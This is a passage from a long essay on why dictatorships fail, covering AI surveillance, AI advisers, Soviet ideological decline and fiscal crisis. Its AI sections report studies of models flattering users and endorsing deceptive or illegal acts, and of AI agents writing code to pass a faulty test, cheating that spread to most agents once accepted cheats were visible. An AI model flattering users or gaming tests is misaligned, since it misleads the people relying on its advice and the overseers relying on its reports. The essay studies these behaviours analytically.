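Knowing exactly how many people disliked him would not let a ruler predict the kind of sudden revolt that Kuran describes. He could try to use AI to predict one from past protests, but there would be few examples from a country where protest was rare.

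### Finding a few opponents among millions

A ruler may care more about who is plotting against him than about what most people think. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot identify plotters reliably, because of what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that scores people for risk needs a cutoff. If the police set it low, they catch more opponents but also harass more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Raising the cutoff reduces this harassment but misses more opponents.

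The dilemma is worse because serious opponents are rare. Suppose ten people in a population of a million are real threats, and a test is right 99% of the time about both the innocent and the guilty. It will probably flag all ten threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, or 1% of the rest. A flagged person then has only about one chance in a thousand of being a real threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the result depends on using a single test that is 99% accurate. If the police give everyone who fails it a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, the number of innocent people who fail both is about 100.

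| Tests a person must fail | Innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged | Share of those flagged who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Two | About 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| Three | About 1 | 9.7 | 91% |

These figures are averages, and they hold only if the tests make different mistakes. If both tests use a man's text messages, a sarcastic joke might make him fail both. If half of the innocent people who failed the first test also failed the second, 5,000 would remain. A second test would do better if it used different evidence, such as people's travel or spending.

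Human investigators can also serve as the second test. The workload may be manageable, although Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that investigators would become a bottleneck. About six investigators could spend an hour on each of 10,000 people in a year. In a country of 1.4 billion, the same test would flag 14 million people, and checking them in a year would take nearly 8,000 investigators. A large police state could afford that many, even without AI doing any of the checking.

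The rarity of opponents is therefore a weak reason to think that better AI would not help. Anastasopoulos and Lian give two better reasons. One is that people change their behavior once they know what the police are looking for. They use new slang, leave their phones at home, or talk in person. A model trained on last month's behavior may miss them, and after it is retrained, they can change their behavior again. Better AI could adapt faster, but it would still need some trace to work from, and two people who meet in a field without phones leave very little.

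Their other reason is that local officials can manipulate the system. During the pandemic, China gave people colored health codes, and a red code could stop them from traveling. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. Anyone in Beijing who trusted the codes would have seen a health risk instead of a banking scandal. A more accurate model of infection would not have prevented this, because the officials were overriding the system.

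False alarms matter more in some regimes than in others. Anastasopoulos and Lian think they create grievances that eventually force a government to back down, and they cite China's sudden retreat from its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, though economic strain also contributed. But Stalin's police arrested innocent people in huge numbers without losing control. In Iran, AI cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or millions of people from joining protests in January 2026, and the government survived by using extreme violence. Once a ruler can count on his enforcers to use that much force, a false alarm does little more than waste police time.

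The dilemma is also less severe when a ruler watches his own elite. Suppose five of his 500 most senior officials are plotting against him. The same 99% accurate test would flag about five plotters and five innocent officials, so about half of those flagged would be guilty. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works better on people the state already has reason to watch. Insiders overthrow many dictators, so AI may be most useful against the group that poses the greatest threat.

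### An adviser that cannot be bribed

A ruler who has good data still needs someone to interpret it. An AI with no stake in the opposition would remove the trade-off between loyalty and competence in the model from *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*

Without betrayal, the ruler loses power only when he is vulnerable and the adviser honestly fails to notice. The probability of this is

q(1 − θ)

where q is again the chance that the ruler is vulnerable and θ is the adviser's competence. In the earlier example, with q at 0.2, an able human adviser with a θ of 0.9 left the ruler with a 14.6% chance of losing power in each period, mostly because of betrayal. An equally able AI that never lied would reduce this to 2%. If its θ were 0.99, the chance would be 0.2%, and a perfect adviser would reduce it to zero.

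The ruler would take precautions in 26% of periods with the less able AI, compared with 7.8% with the able human, who often hid the danger. He would still be better off with the AI. If losing office is as bad as six periods of precautions, his average loss falls from the equivalent of 0.95 periods of precautions to 0.38. He could also get competent advice on wars and harvests, instead of relying on people he chose for their loyalty.

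But people build and maintain the AI, and some of them could betray the ruler. An engineer who can read the AI's conclusions and change them before the ruler sees them is in the same position as a human adviser, but with better information. In the earlier example, an adviser with a θ of 0.9 would lie for any reward above 3.7. With the same wage and punishment, an engineer relying on an AI with a θ of 0.99 would lie for any reward above about 1.2, because he could be almost certain that the ruler would fall. A more accurate AI could therefore make its engineers more dangerous to the ruler.

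The ruler could have separate teams build two systems and take precautions if either warned him. As with a council of advisers, this works only if the teams cannot coordinate a betrayal. The teams must also use different underlying models.

### Flattery

An AI adviser could also mislead a ruler without anyone bribing it, because AI models often give people the answers they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

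Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this makes people's decisions worse. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to either an ordinary AI model or a version instructed to be more flattering.

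The ordinary model flattered people. Its answers were 29 percentage points more likely to include an argument if it supported what the person already wanted to do. But people who talked to it ended up less extreme, and on average the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Talking to it also made people more accurate on questions with right answers. This is probably because the model's answers still contained useful things they had not considered. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected AI to push people further apart.

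More flattery weakened this benefit. The model with the new instructions was 59 percentage points more likely to raise supportive arguments. It moderated people's choices less, although it did not push them significantly further apart than having no AI. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard questions to 54 other models and found no clear trend toward more flattery over time.

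Cheng et al. (2026) found more harm when people talked to AI about real conflicts they had with others. Flattering AI made them more certain that they were right and more eager to use the model again. When asked for personal advice, models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the models also endorsed 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

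Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who used AI with people who did not, while Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared flattering AI with more critical AI. So AI advice could be better than no advice and still be worse than advice from a more critical AI. The kind of decision may matter too, because a dictator who has hated a neighboring country for twenty years is more like someone in a bitter quarrel than someone choosing an investment.

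Neither experiment included a user who could imprison the people who built the AI. If a dictator punishes engineers because their model criticized his plan, the next team has a strong reason to train a more agreeable one. The AI's advice would then reflect its engineers' fear, even though the AI would feel none. A dictator who has surrounded himself with flatterers for decades might also want more flattery from an AI, although Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not.

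### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

A government that relied on AI would probably use many systems to collect and process reports, and these systems could mislead each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Each agent had to write a computer program, but one of the tests used to check it expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault. Some agents broke their instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

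When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and 4% when they could see only honest work. Officials behave similarly if they see a colleague praised for reporting an impossible harvest.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating programs, but other agents could still see the rejected work, and 34% of those agents cheated too. A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early. When a cheat was already labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

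These results weaken the argument that AI managers, having no bonuses to protect, would report honestly to a central planner. Vaid's agents had no bonuses or careers either, but they cheated to pass a test, and many cited the system's acceptance of earlier cheating as a reason.

But the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a cheat accepted. This may not hold in every setting, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than the OpenAI model did. In Vaid's largest experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next. Developers may therefore be able to train this behavior out of their models, and a government could reduce it by checking work against hidden tests before accepting it.

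### What better AI would leave unsolved

Flattery and copied cheating look like faults of present systems, since some models do much less of both than others. Better AI should also produce fewer false alarms. But some of what a dictator wants to know depends on decisions that others have not yet made. When Argentina's junta planned its invasion of the Falkland Islands, Britain had not yet decided how to respond. According to *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the junta had some reason to expect a muted reaction. A better adviser might have given a British counterattack a higher probability, but it could not have been certain what Britain would do.

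AI would be more useful for judging an enemy's existing strength. In 1941 the German army badly underestimated how many divisions the Soviet Union could raise, and a better analysis of Soviet factories and population might have given a more realistic figure. But the enemy would have AI too and could use it to hide equipment or create false signals, so an advantage in intelligence may not last long when both sides have similar technology.

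Censorship could also damage a regime's own AI. Chinese rules require models on the domestic market to censor politically sensitive subjects. Pan told Truex that she once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When its answer mentioned Mao, the whole conversation disappeared, including the practical information she needed. Roberts had trouble getting DeepSeek to analyze Chinese legal documents. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself, but the officials who prepare his options might use a censored one, or be afraid to pass on the uncensored one's answers.

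Harari later gave more weight to the difficulty of controlling AI. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Philosophy Now's review of his book, points out that a ruler cannot send an AI to the gulag. But he can retrain it, switch it off or change its instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann made their model more flattering just by changing its instructions. Mao had to dismiss a defense minister in front of the Party leadership to silence a warning about famine. Silencing an AI would be easier, and fewer people would know that it had warned the ruler.

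## Loss of belief among ruling elites

A ruler who knows the facts still needs people to act on them. Fear and pay secure some obedience, but many scholars think the Communist regimes also depended on their officials' belief in communism, and fell because the officials had lost it. Ideological exhaustion means that a regime's elite no longer believes the doctrine that justifies its rule. This explanation applies mainly to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, because Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge fell while their founders were still in charge.

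### How officials stopped believing

Communist parties made promises that people could check, unlike religious promises of a better life after death. In its 1961 program, the Soviet Communist Party promised to overtake American output per head by 1970 and to largely build a communist society by 1980.

The sociologist Paul Hollander studied how communist officials dealt with their disappointment. His book *Political Will and Personal Belief* (1999) tells the life stories of 22 Soviet and East European Communists, including defectors, party leaders and secret policemen. According to a review by Reichman (2000), *Decline and Fall of Soviet Communism*, some of them blamed individuals such as Stalin for ruining a good plan. Others first lost faith in the economy, which fell short of its promises and lagged behind the West. Only a few, such as Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev, found a basic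 flaw in communist theory.

Someone who blamed Stalin could go on believing in communism. Petro Grigorenko, a Soviet general who became a dissident, recalled that he had seen many things but was "unable to generalize" from them (quoted in First Things' *Political Will and Personal Belief*, another review of the book). Hollander found that bad experiences did little to weaken an official's faith in communism as long as his other beliefs, habits and privileges stayed in place.

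The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak describes a different process in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), which draws on interviews, letters, diaries and official texts. Stalin could rule on whether a statement was good Marxism. After he died, nobody had that authority, so officials kept to phrases that others had already used, and their speeches became nearly interchangeable. At meetings of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, members raised their hands for resolutions they had not listened to. The vote showed that they were normal members and allowed the meeting to end, but it did not express an opinion.

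In *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, Platt and Nathans (2011) find an earlier stage of this in a 1969 story by Natalia Baranskaya. The heroine, a laboratory worker with two children, has to fill in a survey for women about childbearing. She tells her colleagues that she had her children "purely out of considerations of state" and challenges them to beat her in quantity and quality. Later she has to speak at a compulsory political seminar without having prepared, so she strings together stock phrases about contradictions. She knows which words the occasion requires and uses them without attacking the system or connecting them with her own life.

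The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick criticized Yurchak for explaining the Soviet collapse by language alone. He replied that he was explaining what made the collapse possible and why nobody expected it, not what caused it. Platt and Nathans answered that describing what made the collapse possible is already part of explaining it. They connected the empty language with habits that did practical damage, such as absenteeism, drinking at work and a general lack of interest in fixing the economy.

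A more serious limitation is that most of Yurchak's subjects were people who avoided both Party activism and open dissent, not rulers. His work helps explain why so few of the Party's roughly 15 million members did anything to defend it in August 1991, but it is weaker evidence about the rulers.

The Party's recruitment methods did not select for belief either. Steven Solnick's *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (1996) notes that by 1984 more than half of the Komsomol's new members were fourteen, the minimum age. The organization had membership targets to meet, and joining revealed little about what anyone thought. Meanwhile, Stalin had killed much of the founding generation of believers in the 1930s, and old age removed most of the rest, leaving more room for the careerists Caplan describes.

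After Stalin's death, the Soviet state used less terror and relied more on colleagues to keep each other in line, through volunteer patrols and "comrades' courts." Platt and Nathans take this point from the sociologist Oleg Kharkhordin. Such supervision works only if colleagues care whether others conform.

### From disbelief to collapse

An official who no longer believes in communism still wants to keep privileges such as his country house and driver, so private doubts alone don't bring down a government.

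Hollander thinks the loss of belief led to collapse by weakening rulers' will to use force. Someone who believes he is building a perfect society can excuse more killing than someone who wants a comfortable career. According to First Things, Hollander traces the decline to 1956, when Khrushchev acknowledged Stalin's crimes, and argues that none of Stalin's successors had his determination to eliminate every threat.

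Events only partly support this. Gorbachev let the East European governments fall without sending troops. But Soviet forces killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than 100 in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. The government could still use violence, but it did not keep using it on the scale that might have ended the protests.

The evidence about what these officials believed is also thin. Hollander's 22 cases come almost entirely from published memoirs, and the 50 or so interviews he added were with lesser figures, mainly from Hungary and Czechoslovakia. In the 1990s a former Communist official had good reason to claim he had doubted for years. Hollander also finds that people who defected decades earlier gave much the same diagnosis as the leaders of the 1980s. Reichman therefore asks why disillusion, if it was enough to bring down the system, had not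 spread and done so sooner.

The economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir suggested a more selfish motive in *Revolution from Above* (1997). Most Soviet privileges came with a post. A factory director could use a state car and country house, but he could not sell them or leave them to his children, and he lost them if he lost his job. Gorbachev's plan for a more democratic socialism threatened even these privileges, whereas the director might end up owning the factory if it became private property. Kotz and Weir argue that much of the elite came to see this in the late 1980s and backed Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader who promised a rapid move to capitalism. Changing sides was easy because most of the elite had long since stopped caring about ideology.

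Kotz and Weir interviewed more than 50 people, including former officials, and used opinion polls to argue that public pressure did not cause the Soviet collapse. Few Soviet citizens wanted American-style capitalism. In March 1991, nine months before the Soviet Union dissolved, 76% of voters in a referendum chose to keep it together, although six of the fifteen republics boycotted the vote.

Simon Clarke, a sociologist who reviewed the book, thinks it has little evidence about the elite itself. It repeatedly cites a survey of 73 people described as the Moscow elite, more than three-quarters of whom favored capitalism. Only two-thirds of them had ever belonged to the Party, and none held a senior post. Clarke adds that many of the first capitalists were younger people who went into business because the old men at the top blocked their promotion. He thinks the real elite was mostly passive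 and adjusted to each new policy as it always had.

Clarke's criticism counts against the idea that the elite led the change, but not the idea that it stood to gain from it. Officials who expect to do well under the next system only need to stop defending the present one, not overthrow it.

In *Stealing the State* (1998), Solnick explains the speed of the Soviet collapse by comparing it to a bank run. He used archives and interviews to study three institutions: the Komsomol, the system that assigned graduates to jobs, and military conscription. Even before Gorbachev, superiors had only weak control over the officials who ran them. Once reforms began, officials openly disobeyed and seized the property they were supposed to manage.

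Suppose each official controls property worth 100 to him if he can steal it and keep it. If the central authorities punish him, he loses 400. If he stays honest, he keeps a job worth 30. The authorities can punish ten officials a year. If 20 officials steal in a year, each has a 50% chance of punishment, and a thief loses 150 on average. If 100 steal, the chance falls to 10%, and a thief gains 50 on average, which is more than the 30 he would get by staying honest.

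In this example, a cynic does better by stealing once there are at least 72 thieves. An official who believes in the organization so strongly that he would lose another 40 by betraying it stays honest until there are 167. Doubling the number of people the authorities can punish would deter the cynic nearly as well, since he would then wait until there were 143. Belief and punishment can substitute for each other, and Soviet leaders had let both decline.

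Victor Nee and Peng Lian, whom Solnick cites, built a related model in which each party activist becomes more likely to turn opportunist as others do, and opportunism spreads down from senior officials. Solnick adds that an official who sees his colleagues stealing learns that the organization may not last and that he may be left with nothing if he waits.

The Komsomol came close to this pattern. In 1987 its leaders announced new financial rules, tried them out in 56 large branches, and then extended them to the rest. By 1989 its different levels had almost completely separate budgets. The central leadership put money into banks and companies, partly to protect it from the organization's breakup. One of these ventures, Menatep, became a commercial giant. In March 1991 the Komsomol's head told Solnick that a republic's branch would have no claim on such investments if it left. By then the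 Lithuanian and Estonian branches had already closed or broken away. That September the leaders met in a Moscow hotel and dissolved the 73-year-old organization. According to History News Network's *Soviet Union's school for capitalists*, nobody wept because there was "too much property at stake."

China's reforms gave local officials even more freedom, but they did not start a run on state property. Solnick argues that this was because the Chinese leadership kept its ability to monitor officials and its reputation for punishing them. New forms of mixed ownership also made stealing state property less attractive. His explanation does not depend on Chinese officials believing in communism more than Soviet ones did.

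### Cynics who stay in power

In Beijing in 1989 and in Moscow in 1991, hard-liners tried to save Communist rule without appealing to Communist doctrine. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* (1991), written the month after the Moscow coup, points out that both groups turned straight to force. Force worked in Beijing because Deng Xiaoping, the chief reformer, sided with the hard-liners and had just enough authority to overcome divisions in the army. The article suggests that the Soviet system might have survived too if Gorbachev had joined the plotters in Moscow.

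Elites can also change what they claim to believe. Dimitrov's *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* counts ten Communist regimes that fell between 1989 and 1991 and five that survived: China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba. It includes changes to ideology among the adaptations that can keep such a regime going. A party that has given up on world revolution can instead justify its rule by appealing to national pride or economic growth. Reichman thinks that if Gorbachev's reforms had been even modestly successful, the Soviet Communist Party might have patched together a new doctrine that was good enough to carry on with, however cynical and self-contradictory.

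Hollander's explanation also has a problem with timing. He accepts that commitment to revolutionary Marxism had become mostly formal long before 1989, so this loss of belief cannot by itself explain why the regime fell when it did, though it may explain why so few people tried to save it.

### Was Gorbachev too mild or too sincere?

Caplan's (2010) version of the argument puts more weight on what the elite was willing to do than on what it believed. Replying to a fellow blogger who had blamed the Soviet collapse on the "moral rot" of corruption, Caplan argued that the rot was at its worst in the 1930s, when Stalin was killing millions and the regime was secure. In his view, the regime fell because half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev took over, and they "just weren't evil enough to retain power." Caplan thinks Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, starting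 with active dissidents and working up to anyone who had ever visited the West, and would still be in power.

Nobody can test this claim, and it leaves out the people who would have had to do the killing. Hollander says that well-educated careerists were the most common type in the KGB, the Soviet secret police. They might have obeyed a new Stalin, but they had joined a service that offered foreign travel and a good salary. The coup plotters of August 1991 also could not rely on their elite units.

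Disbelief and reluctance to use violence also don't always go together. By most accounts Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief, cared little for doctrine and killed without hesitation. Gorbachev may have been the reverse, a believer who was reluctant to kill. He went on defending socialism after the August coup, when he had nothing left to gain by it, and Hollander places him among the leaders who wanted to reform the system while keeping its basic structure. This is hard to reconcile with Caplan's view that he was mostly an opportunist.

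If Gorbachev was sincere, the reforms that ended the regime came from one of its last believers. A complete cynic would have had less reason to repair communism and could have left it alone and enjoyed his privileges, much as the leaders of the 1970s did. A leader who believes a regime's promises may therefore endanger it more than one who no longer does.

### Disbelief without foreigners or successors

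Some of the disbelief clearly came from outside comparison, and in those cases it is not a separate cause of collapse. Yakovlev studied at Columbia University in the late 1950s and later spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Several of Hollander's other subjects complained that their economy lagged behind the West's.

People also lost faith because of events at home. Viktor Kravchenko, one of the early defectors in Hollander's book, was a Party member who saw the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s. In his memoirs he describes serious doubts that began years before he moved to the United States. The four East European leaders whom Hollander studied, including Imre Nagy of Hungary and Alexander Dubček of Czechoslovakia, had all spent time in Russia, which was less free than their own countries, and what they learned there partly caused their disillusion.

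Another case is the death of Lin Biao in China in 1971. Mao had named him as his successor, and propaganda had praised him for years as Mao's most loyal follower, but he died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. The Party then had to tell the public that he had been plotting to kill Mao. Many Chinese later said that they stopped believing the Party then. Mao was still alive and had not softened, and China had very little contact with the West, so neither succession nor foreign comparison explains their change of mind.

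These people compared the regime with its own claims. A government can keep foreigners out, but it cannot easily hide a doctrine it makes everyone study. A world government with an official doctrine would have the same problem.

Disbelief would not necessarily destroy a regime that had fixed its problems with succession, outside comparison and disloyal enforcers. Hollander's explanation requires a leader who will not give the order to shoot, or soldiers who will not carry it out. Solnick's requires officials who can ignore their superiors without fear of the consequences. In Kotz and Weir's account, the elite could choose capitalism only after Gorbachev had allowed open debate about the country's future. If the ruler never softened and the enforcers always obeyed, a cynical elite would work badly and steal what it could, but it could not let the regime fall. After Lin Biao's death, China's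 leaders kept control for five more years without changing course, and major reform began only after Mao died.

The one exception is the ruler himself. A living leader can change his mind, but the three-weakness account treats his death as the moment of danger. Khrushchev approved arrests and executions under Stalin, then later freed prisoners and denounced Stalin. Shevardnadze ran the police in Soviet Georgia before he became Gorbachev's foreign minister and a critic of the whole system. He wrote that it is "agonizingly difficult" to admit having "worshiped the wrong god."

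Such a change is hard to find among the founders and the worst tyrants. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all kept to their aims until they died, but each ruled for less than thirty years. If medicine or some other technology kept a dictator alive for centuries, he would have far longer to become disappointed or bored. Keeping him alive would then solve the succession problem only if he also kept his beliefs.

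### AI as a permanent believer

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI could give a ruler permanently loyal supporters. Human belief fades because people die, become disappointed and notice that others are getting ahead by pretending. An AI model is a file of numbers that does not change in storage, so a regime could save one in its founding year and run it a century later. If experience changed the model's behavior, engineers could restore the saved copy, whereas the Soviet Party could not bring back the Bolsheviks of 1917.

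AI might also allow a regime to survive without its elite's belief in the doctrine. In the bank-run example, the authorities could punish ten thieves a year, and a cynic did better by stealing once there were 72 thieves. If AI monitoring let the authorities punish 100 a year, he would stay honest until there were 715. A ruler may therefore find it easier to monitor a cynical elite than to convince it.

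But to make an AI a true believer, someone has to decide what it should believe. Harari points out in *Nexus* that governments often write down principles they have no intention of following. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of thought and speech. Russians know not to rely on this, but a chatbot that learned the country's values from its constitution might conclude that free speech was one of them. Soviet dissidents caused similar trouble in December 1965, when a small group gathered in Pushkin Square in Moscow to demand that the government respect its own constitution, and the police took them away.

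Harari's example assumes that AI is bad at spotting insincerity. Today's models are trained on enough history and satire to recognize that a government may not mean what it promises. A model trained on a regime's conduct as well as its speeches will learn that the doctrine is for show. It may then treat the doctrine as careerist officials do, as something to repeat but not act on. Its engineers could tell it which promises to ignore, but they would have to write down exceptions that officials usually leave unspoken, and revise them whenever the policy changed.

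It would also be difficult to tell whether the training had worked. In 2024 a research institute under China's internet regulator announced a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping's political thought. Such a system can produce a doctrinally correct speech on request, but the Komsomol secretaries whom Yurchak studied could do the same, and their speeches were no evidence of belief. The ruler would need to know how his AI behaved when the doctrine conflicted with its other instructions.

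A dictator would also have to choose between an AI that serves the founding doctrine and one that serves him. An AI that serves him will follow him when his beliefs change, and will need someone else to obey after he dies. One that serves the doctrine may resist him when he wants to compromise. Lenin, for example, brought back private trade in 1921 because the economy was in ruins and sailors had rebelled. An AI that refused to allow this might have preserved the doctrine but made him lose control of the country. Most dictators would probably prefer an obedient AI, even though it would not make their ideas permanent.

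A regime with foreign rivals could not rely for long on the model it started with, because its rivals would have better ones. Each time it adopted a more capable model, its engineers would have to give it the old values, which they might no longer share. The old model could help check the new one, but it would be evaluating a system more capable than itself. This is the succession problem with models in place of leaders. A world government would have no rivals, so it could avoid the problem by keeping the old model.

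In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) rejects the idea of machine loyalty. He argues that strong states depend on loyalty, sacrifice, honor and commitment, which AI can only simulate, and on threats, which do not work on AI. He expects autonomous agents to copy themselves, move across borders and develop in ways no government can control, making authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

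Veitch's argument is philosophical, and he reports no tests of how AI agents behave. If a robot soldier always fires when the ruler tells it to, the ruler has little reason to care whether it loves him. Engineers can also retrain or delete an AI that disobeys, provided they notice and still control the machines it runs on. But human commitment has a practical use that imitation may not replace, because a committed official does what the regime wants even when nobody is checking and no instruction covers the case. To replace that official, an AI would need to do the same in situations very unlike its training.

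In Vaid's experiments, AI agents copied cheating that the system had accepted. Solnick's officials changed their behavior in much the same way after they saw colleagues take property and go unpunished. This suggests that a government of AI officials could suffer something like a bank run even if none of them lost any of their beliefs, unless its models resisted cheating, as some of Vaid's did.

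## Fiscal crisis and the cost of holding power

A ruler whose officials no longer believe in the regime can still pay them and punish them, but both cost money. A state is in fiscal crisis when it can no longer raise enough from taxes, resource sales and borrowing to pay for what keeps it in power. Some historians and economists think such a crisis did more to end Communist rule in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe than lost belief or popular protest did.

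### A dictator's budget

Suppose a state spends 100 a year: 25 on its army and police, 30 on keeping food and rent cheap, 30 on investment and 15 on debt payments. It raises 60 in taxes, earns 30 by selling oil abroad and borrows the other 10. If the price of oil then halves, the same oil brings in only 15, and the ruler has to find another 15.

| Choice | Who gets angry | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
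| Raise taxes by a quarter | Workers and firms | People work less or hide more of their income |
| Halve the subsidies | Everyone who buys bread or pays rent | Protests, and more work for the police |
| Halve investment | Ministries, regional bosses and factory managers | Lower output in later years |
| Cut the army and police by 60% | Generals, arms makers and the enforcers themselves | The ruler is weaker if anyone challenges him |
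| Stop paying debts | Foreign lenders | The state saves 15 but loses the 10 it was borrowing |
| Borrow 15 more | Almost nobody at first | Interest payments grow |
| Print 15 | People with savings or fixed wages | Prices rise, or shops empty if the state fixes prices |

Borrowing is tempting because it delays the anger. The historian Fritz Bartel, interviewed in Toynbee Prize Foundation's *U.S. foreign policy, Cold War history, and history of capitalism* (2024), says one purpose of debt is to put off political conflict. But suppose oil stays cheap, and each year the state borrows the missing 15 at 10% interest, plus whatever it needs to pay the interest on these loans. After ten years it will owe an extra 239. The interest on that will be about 24 a year, more than the original gap.

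Printing money only helps a state pay bills in its own currency. Foreign grain sellers want hard currency, meaning money accepted abroad, which a closed economy must earn or borrow. A government can therefore pay all its workers on time and still be unable to import enough grain to feed its cities.

Cutting subsidies saves less than it seems to, because angry people need more policing. Let c be the extra security spending that each unit of cuts makes necessary. To save 15 overall, the ruler has to cut subsidies by

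15 / (1 − c)

If c is one-third, he has to cut 22.5 of the 30. If c is one-half, he has to cut all 30, and if it is any higher, he can't close the gap this way.

### Soviet grain and oil

The economist Yegor Gaidar, who directed Russia's economic reforms after the Soviet collapse, argues in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007) that the end of the Soviet Union can be told as a story about grain and oil. His account begins with Stalin's seizure of the peasants' land, which did lasting damage to farming. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the state obtained about 65 million tons of grain a year from its farms, while the urban population grew by 80 million. Russia had been the world's largest grain exporter before the First World War, but the Soviet Union became the largest importer, buying more than Japan and China combined.

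Japan paid for its food with manufactured goods, but few foreigners wanted Soviet ones. Nikolai Ryzhkov, Gorbachev's prime minister, told colleagues that nobody would take Soviet machinery, so the country exported mainly raw materials. Oil from western Siberia paid for the grain. Output there grew twelvefold in the twelve years after 1970, although experts warned that it could not keep growing so fast. An earlier prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, used to call the head of the main oil enterprise to say that the bread situation was awful and ask for three million tons of oil above the plan.

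In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop limiting its oil output to keep prices up. The average oil price in 1986 was about half that of 1985. Gaidar puts the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year. Official trade figures show a smaller fall at first. Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Export Volume, Revenues Slide* reports that total exports fell from 72.7 billion rubles in 1985 to 68.8 billion in 1989 and 60.9 billion in 1990. But these totals include sales to Communist allies, which mostly did not pay in hard currency, so they are a poor measure of how much foreign grain the country could buy.

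Gaidar describes three ways the government could have adapted. It could have made its East European allies pay hard currency for oil, but that would have meant giving up what the Soviet Union had won in the Second World War, and a leader who proposed it in 1985 might have lost his job. It could have cut food imports by $20 billion, which would have meant rationing at wartime levels. Or it could have cut military industry, which would have turned regional and industrial bosses against it, because many cities depended entirely on arms orders.

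The leadership borrowed instead of doing any of these things. Soviet foreign debt rose from roughly $30 billion in 1985 to more than $50 billion in 1989. That year the government tried to get 300 banks to join a large loan, but only five were willing. It then had to turn to Western governments, which could attach political conditions. Gaidar says Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion.

The domestic budget was deteriorating too. The CIA's *USSR*, a 1988 research paper, estimated that the 1987 deficit was six times the 1984 deficit and equal to about 7% of national output. The government was covering it mostly by printing money. In October 1988 Moscow announced a deficit for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Move to Overcome Budget Deficit*. The finance minister expected a shortfall of $58 billion in 1989, or about 7% of spending. By August 1989 the official figure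 was 120 billion rubles, almost a quarter of spending, according to Latsis's *Economic Reform in USSR*.

The state fixed most prices, so printing rubles did not raise them. People had more money but nothing more to buy, so they emptied the shops and saved what they could not spend. Farms and factories had less reason to sell their products for rubles.

Then the central government lost much of its tax income. The republics collected taxes and passed a share to Moscow. At the end of 1990 the Russian republic, led by Boris Yeltsin, decided to hand over only a small part of what the center had asked for, and during 1991 other republics also held back money. In November 1991 the Soviet foreign trade bank told the leadership that it had no money left.

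### Bad luck or bad policy

Latsis, writing while the Soviet Union still existed, blamed the deficit mainly on the fall in oil prices, which would mean the government was partly unlucky. But an article in The Moscow Times points to the government's own decisions. In 1985 Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol, which cost the budget 15 billion rubles in taxes in its first year, about as much as the fall in oil prices. Subsidies cost even more. Shops sold food below cost and the state paid the difference, because the leadership thought cheap food prevented protests. By 1990 these subsidies had reached 15% of national output.

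If the oil and alcohol losses had each continued at 15 billion rubles a year, they would account for 30 billion of the 120-billion deficit in 1989. The other three-quarters must have had other causes, so cheap oil cannot explain most of the budget deficit. It explains more of the hard-currency shortage, because extra vodka taxes would have come in rubles, which foreign farmers did not want.

Gorbachev also found it hard to cut spending. In *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2016), the historian Chris Miller argues that Gorbachev understood China's economic reforms and tried to copy them, but powerful interests stopped him. According to *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, Guriev's review of the book, Gorbachev's failure to overcome the farm and industrial lobbies eventually bankrupted the state. In Miller's account, according to a review in *Reviews in History*, the lobbies not only resisted cuts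 but used the reforms as an excuse to demand more money, and the deficit grew from 1985 on.

The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Collapse* (2021), puts more of the blame on the reforms themselves. Soviet firms had held much of their money in accounts they could use to pay each other but could not freely turn into cash. Laws passed in 1987 and 1988 gave firms and new private cooperatives ways around this restriction. Money meant for machinery went into wages, and people had still more cash for the same few goods.

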